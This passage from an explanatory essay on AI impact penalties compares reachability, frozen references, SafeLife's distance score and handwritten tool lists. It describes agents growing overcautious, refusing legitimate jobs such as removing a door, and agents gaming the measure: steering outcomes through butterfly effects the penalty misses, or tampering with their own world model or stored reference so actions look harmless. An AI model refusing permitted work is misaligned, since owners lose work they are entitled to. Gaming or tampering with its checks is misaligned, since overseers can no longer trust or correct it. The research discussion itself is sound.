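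Tools are harder to freeze because they are part of the state. Suppose the frozen carrier can give orders, and somebody brings home an obedient robot that can mend a vase in two steps. The penalty falls to 0.024 unless the frozen model doesn't include such robots, in which case it stays at 0.794.

Whether an older version is a stricter reference depends on the penalty. With the unreachability penalty, a version that could do less never gives a smaller penalty for the same two states. With relative reachability, it can. If a designer froze the agent when it was still a bumper, the penalty for a broken vase would be only 0.60 points, and every later robot would walk through the vase.

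A frozen copy also keeps its mistakes. Suppose an early version glued a vase in one step by luck and recorded the repair as certain to work. While that copy was in use, every later robot would incur a penalty of about 0.008 for breaking a vase.

### Measuring distance instead

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, scored side effects without using anyone's abilities. Their benchmark is a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid, adds and removes living cells, and earns points for building patterns in marked places or clearing away red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are fragile and often in its way. Yellow patterns grow at random and grow back after a disturbance.

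To score an episode, the benchmark lets the world run on after the agent has finished and records 1,000 states. It does the same for a copy of the world in which the agent never acted. For each type of cell, it then maps how often that type occupies each square in each set of states. The score is the "earth-mover distance" between the two maps, which is the least effort needed to turn one into the other by moving cells. Moving a cell $x$ squares counts as $\tanh(x/5)$, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and never exceeds 1. A cell that has appeared or disappeared counts as 1.

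This score does reflect one kind of reversibility, namely whether the world recovers by itself. If the agent walks through a yellow pattern, the pattern grows back and the two maps end up nearly the same. A green pattern doesn't grow back, so the damage stays in the score. Even an agent that touches nothing gets a small score for the yellow cells, about a tenth of their average number, because the two samples differ by chance.

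A vase doesn't mend itself either, so a score of this kind would count a break in full, no matter how good the robot was at mending. The robot could lower its score only by mending the vase before the episode ended. Such a distance, used as a penalty with the initial inaction baseline, gives a skilled robot a much stronger reason to repair what it breaks. Suppose a broken vase is at distance 1 from a whole one, a mended vase counts as whole, and each step of repair loses the robot 1 point of task reward. The fast mender then gains by mending if the episode has more than about 3 steps left, and the slow mender if it has more than about 13. With relative reachability, the figures were 44 and 54. But the conveyor belt problem remains, because a rescued vase is also at distance 1 from the broken one in the baseline state.

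Wainwright and Eckersley intended their score only for testing. They warned that agents trained on it would learn to do well on the test without learning to avoid side effects in general. For training, they tried a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels where nothing moved by itself, a weight of 1 seemed to be a good compromise between the task and safety, although the agents still did a lot of damage. With larger weights, they tended to do nothing. On levels with random growth, agents trained with the penalty disturbed the yellow patterns more than agents trained without it, because they tried to restore the starting state by destroying new growth. This is the usual fault of the starting-state baseline, so it isn't evidence against measuring distance itself.

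### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong's non-indexical penalty, "twenty billion questions", is also a distance. Naiff and Goel give one way of writing it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_i\bigl|\phi_i(s_t)-\phi_i(s'_t)\bigr|\Bigr]$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a feature of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure these features if the agent can estimate them well enough.

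The advantage over reachability is clearest when the agent builds a second robot. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that under the initial inaction baseline, the second robot doesn't affect this penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on who changed the features. Under the stepwise baseline, it fails like all the other penalties. Naiff and Goel write that an agent's growing power seems to weaken this measure less than it weakens reachability, though a powerful agent can still do more damage.

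But the result depends heavily on the list of features. If each of a hundred vases has its own feature, worth 1 while the vase is whole, the formula above gives a penalty of 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or all of them, which is the "what the hell effect" again. If the list instead has a single feature for the number of whole vases, the penalty is 1 for breaking one vase and 100 for breaking all of them.

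The designer also has to decide how much worse breaking a vase is than moving it. For the fast mender, relative reachability made breaking the vase about eight times as bad as putting it on the shelf. With one feature for each place where the vase could stand and one for "broken", the formula gives both actions a penalty of 1. SafeLife's distance makes destroying an object about five times as bad as moving it one square, but hardly any worse than moving it 20 squares.

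Physical size is no better a guide. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an agent that realizes its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by how much mass moves, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Arbital's *Low impact* says more generally that choosing which variables matter depends on human values and is complicated and fragile. A distance therefore avoids the question of whose abilities count, but the designer must specify by hand much of what reachability was supposed to supply.

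### Coarse models and butterfly effects

A detailed model makes matters worse, because almost any action changes the world in some way. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could affect the weather and so delay a conception by a few seconds, with the result that a different person is born. If such butterfly effects count as side effects, the agent incurs a large penalty for everything it does.

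One suggestion is to measure side effects with a model that, like people's own models, is too weak to foresee butterfly effects. People aren't usually blamed for the distant effects of taking a different route to work, and the agent wouldn't be penalized for such effects either.

The agent itself may foresee butterfly effects, which makes them difficult to handle. On AXRP, Filan contrasted a butterfly whose wings happen to change next year's weather with someone who deliberately sends a hurricane towards a major city. Krakovna said that penalizing the agent for butterfly effects and not penalizing it are both problematic. Without a penalty, the agent has a reason to get what it wants through these effects, but a penalty will create strange incentives of its own.

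For example, suppose a robot can leave a building by either of two doors. The weak model predicts a 2 per cent chance of a storm hitting the city next month, whichever door the robot uses. The robot's own, better model predicts that only the left door leads to a storm. The penalty based on the weak model is zero for both doors, so a robot that would gain even a tenth of a point from the storm uses the left one.

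Krakovna tentatively thought that agents probably shouldn't cause butterfly effects, even when the results are good, because people can't then understand what the agent is doing. Her example was an agent that serves Charlie apricots although he wants biscuits, because the apricots will lead him to vote a certain way. Requiring the agent to act in ways people can understand might give it less reason to do this. She wasn't sure such a requirement would work, and said that nobody has a good definition of butterfly effects.

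Lindner and colleagues reject weaker prediction as a remedy, arguing that an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them. This is a strong objection to limiting what the agent itself can predict. It applies less directly to using a weak model only for the penalty, but the storm example shows that the result is much the same, because the agent has no reason to avoid side effects that the penalty leaves out.

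They are also doubtful about coarse descriptions of the world. Forecasting online sales from broad totals instead of modelling each customer makes sense, but small disturbances can grow until they affect the totals too. They suggest comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. The penalty would depend on how much the agent's actions change the probability of each state, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. Walking about normally, for example, leaves the chance of a storm at 2 per cent, so it isn't penalised. Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this. SafeLife's comparison of 1,000 states with another 1,000 is similar, but it is a test score, not a training penalty.

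Averaging works only if the agent is uncertain about the disturbances. If it knows enough about the weather to tell which door leads to the storm, the change in probability under its own model is 98 percentage points for the left door. Averaging over facts the agent already knows would hide that change.

### Predicting with one model and judging with another

A compromise is to use the agent's best model to predict the actual and baseline states, and to use the fixed reference only to judge what can be reached from each.

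To test this, suppose the fast mender can break a vase either by walking into it or by slamming a door, which shakes a shelf in the next room until the vase falls off an hour later. Only the robot's latest model predicts the second accident. The fixed reference is the carrier, and the simulations run long enough to include the fall, with no discount for the delay.

| Model that predicts | Abilities that judge | Penalty for walking into the vase | Penalty for slamming the door |
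|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | Fast mender's | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Old | Carrier's | 0.794 | 0 |
| Latest | Carrier's | 0.794 | 0.794 |

Only the last combination gives a large penalty in both cases. It would also close the storm loophole, as long as the reference distinguishes a flooded city from a dry one.

But the problem of doing nothing comes back, because the latest model also predicts butterfly effects. If each day is equally likely to be wet or dry, causing a wet day instead of a dry one incurs a penalty of only about 0.01, since the reference can wait for the weather to change. Permanent differences can incur larger penalties. Suppose moving a chair leads to the birth of a different child. If the reference has a separate state for each child, it can't get from one state to the other, so moving the chair incurs an undiscounted penalty of 1/2, or 1.5 points. If it has a single state for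 "a child is born", the penalty is 0.

The reference therefore needs a coarse description of the world, and something has to translate the latest model's predictions into that description. Krakovna hoped a household robot would learn suitable features, such as whether a vase is red or green, from the tasks people gave it. She hoped designers could then use those features in the penalty, but she hadn't tried this.

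The translation can also go wrong later, as the agent learns more. Naiff and Goel worry that an agent's concept of low impact may stop matching what people mean by it. They note that this happens to people too, since someone who loses their faith no longer considers private blasphemy serious. They suggest training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact once the agent has its model of the world, without changing that model. The classifier would then continue to fit the model until the developer replaced the model.

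### What a frozen reference costs

A frozen reference doesn't protect things its model can't represent. Suppose the reference dates from before a family kept its photographs online. If the robot deletes them, the old model's description of the house doesn't change, so the penalty is zero. Better prediction doesn't help, because the robot already foresees the loss, but translating its prediction into the old model's terms leaves the loss out.

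The opposite problem is that a robot may refuse to do things that have become easy to undo. Suppose it has to get a wardrobe into a bedroom, and taking the door off its hinges would save 2 points compared with using the back stairs. The robot can put the door back in two steps, but the reference can't do it at all. If the penalties are the same as for the vase, the robot loses 0.05 points for removing the door when its own abilities count and 2.38 when the reference's do. With the frozen reference, the same penalty that protects the vase makes the robot take the stairs, although its owner would have been happy for it to remove the door and put it back. The owner cares whether the robot will actually put the door back, and neither penalty depends on that.

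Naiff and Goel think it is better for an agent to overestimate its impact than to underestimate it. Overestimating makes the agent somewhat less useful, and the measure only has to be accurate for the low-impact actions the agent should be choosing among. This view is reasonable if the error makes a robot take the stairs, but less so if it makes the robot refuse most of its work.

Somebody will eventually want to update the reference, and updating it on a regular schedule brings back the original problem with a delay. Suppose each new release of the robot mends vases in half the time the previous one took, and the latest needs five steps. The latest release's penalty for breaking a vase is 0.039 if measured by its own abilities, 0.076 by those of the previous release, and 0.145 by those of the release before that. None of these penalties is large enough to make the robot take the detour,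 which would require a reference that needs more than 182 steps to mend a vase.

The agent may also influence the update. If it knows that its present skills will become the new reference next month, it has the same reason as before to learn early how to repair things. Naiff and Goel describe a more direct risk that an agent may alter its own model of the world so that its actions seem to have little impact. They think an agent has even more incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because doing so also helps it achieve its goals in the real world. Keeping the reference separate from everything the agent learns would prevent ordinary training from changing it, but a capable agent might still tamper with the stored copy.

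### The largest penalty over several references

A designer who can't decide on one reference could use several and apply whichever gives the largest penalty. The following is an illustration, not a published method. For references $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$,

$$d_{\max}(s_t;s'_t)=\max_k\,d_{\theta_k}(s_t;s'_t)$$

When two people measure impact differently, Naiff and Goel similarly suggest taking the larger figure, so that an act counts as impactful if it is impactful to anyone.

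With the four robots as references, breaking the vase gives 0.2, 0.794, 0.076 and 0.016, so the penalty is 0.794, the largest of these. If the agent does nothing, the actual and baseline states are the same, so every reference gives 0 and the penalty is 0. This avoids the fault of using strong abilities for one state and weak abilities for the other, which penalized the agent by 0.594 for doing nothing.

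The rule also makes updates safer. Adding a reference can raise the penalty but never lower it, as long as all references use the same set of states, so a developer can add each new release without weakening the protection from older ones. People can be references too. Adding the potter raises the undiscounted penalty for destroying the clay from 1/3 to 2/3. But somebody still has to decide when to remove a reference, and a vase too heavy for any reference to move gets no more than the bumper's 0.2.

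How much the rule reduces a robot's usefulness depends on how many points the job is worth. No single comparison gives a penalty above 1, so at a weight of 3 the robot loses at most 3 points each time it makes a change, and an omelette worth 50 points is still well worth making. Under this rule, any weight between about 2.5 and 48 leads every robot to make the omelette and go round the vase, even if breaking the eggs incurs the full penalty of 1. When the penalty depended on the robot's own abilities, there was no such range for the fast mender.

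The robot gives up small jobs instead, and more of them as the list of references grows, because a change counts as permanent if even one reference can't undo it. Suppose each reference can't undo a fifth of the useful temporary changes around the house, and that their gaps are independent. An undiscounted unreachability penalty would then leave 80 per cent of these changes unpenalised with one reference, 33 per cent with five, and 11 per cent with ten. A robot with ten references would rarely take a door off its hinges, even if it could quickly put the door back. In practice, the gaps would probably overlap, since most robots find the same things difficult, and the robot would then give up fewer jobs.

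### Rules written by people

People can also decide for themselves which actions are hard to undo, without calculating reachability. Kang and colleagues tested one such yardstick, a handwritten list of reversible tools. The list stays just as strict when the agent learns to repair things, and anyone can read and correct it. But it has much the same drawbacks as a frozen reference. It blocked some legitimate requests, and a single entry for each tool may be too crude, since Waghmare and Sufi found that the same call can be reversible in one setting and not in another.

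Naiff and Goel described ChatGPT in similar terms in 2023. In their view, its developers had treated certain answers as side effects, such as expressing its own preferences or playing a romantic partner, and refusing to answer counted as doing nothing. They noted that users had already found many ways around these limits, and suggested that training a model to avoid high-impact behaviour in general might be harder to evade than a separate rule for each case. They also warned that the model might learn to exploit mistakes in the measure of impact.
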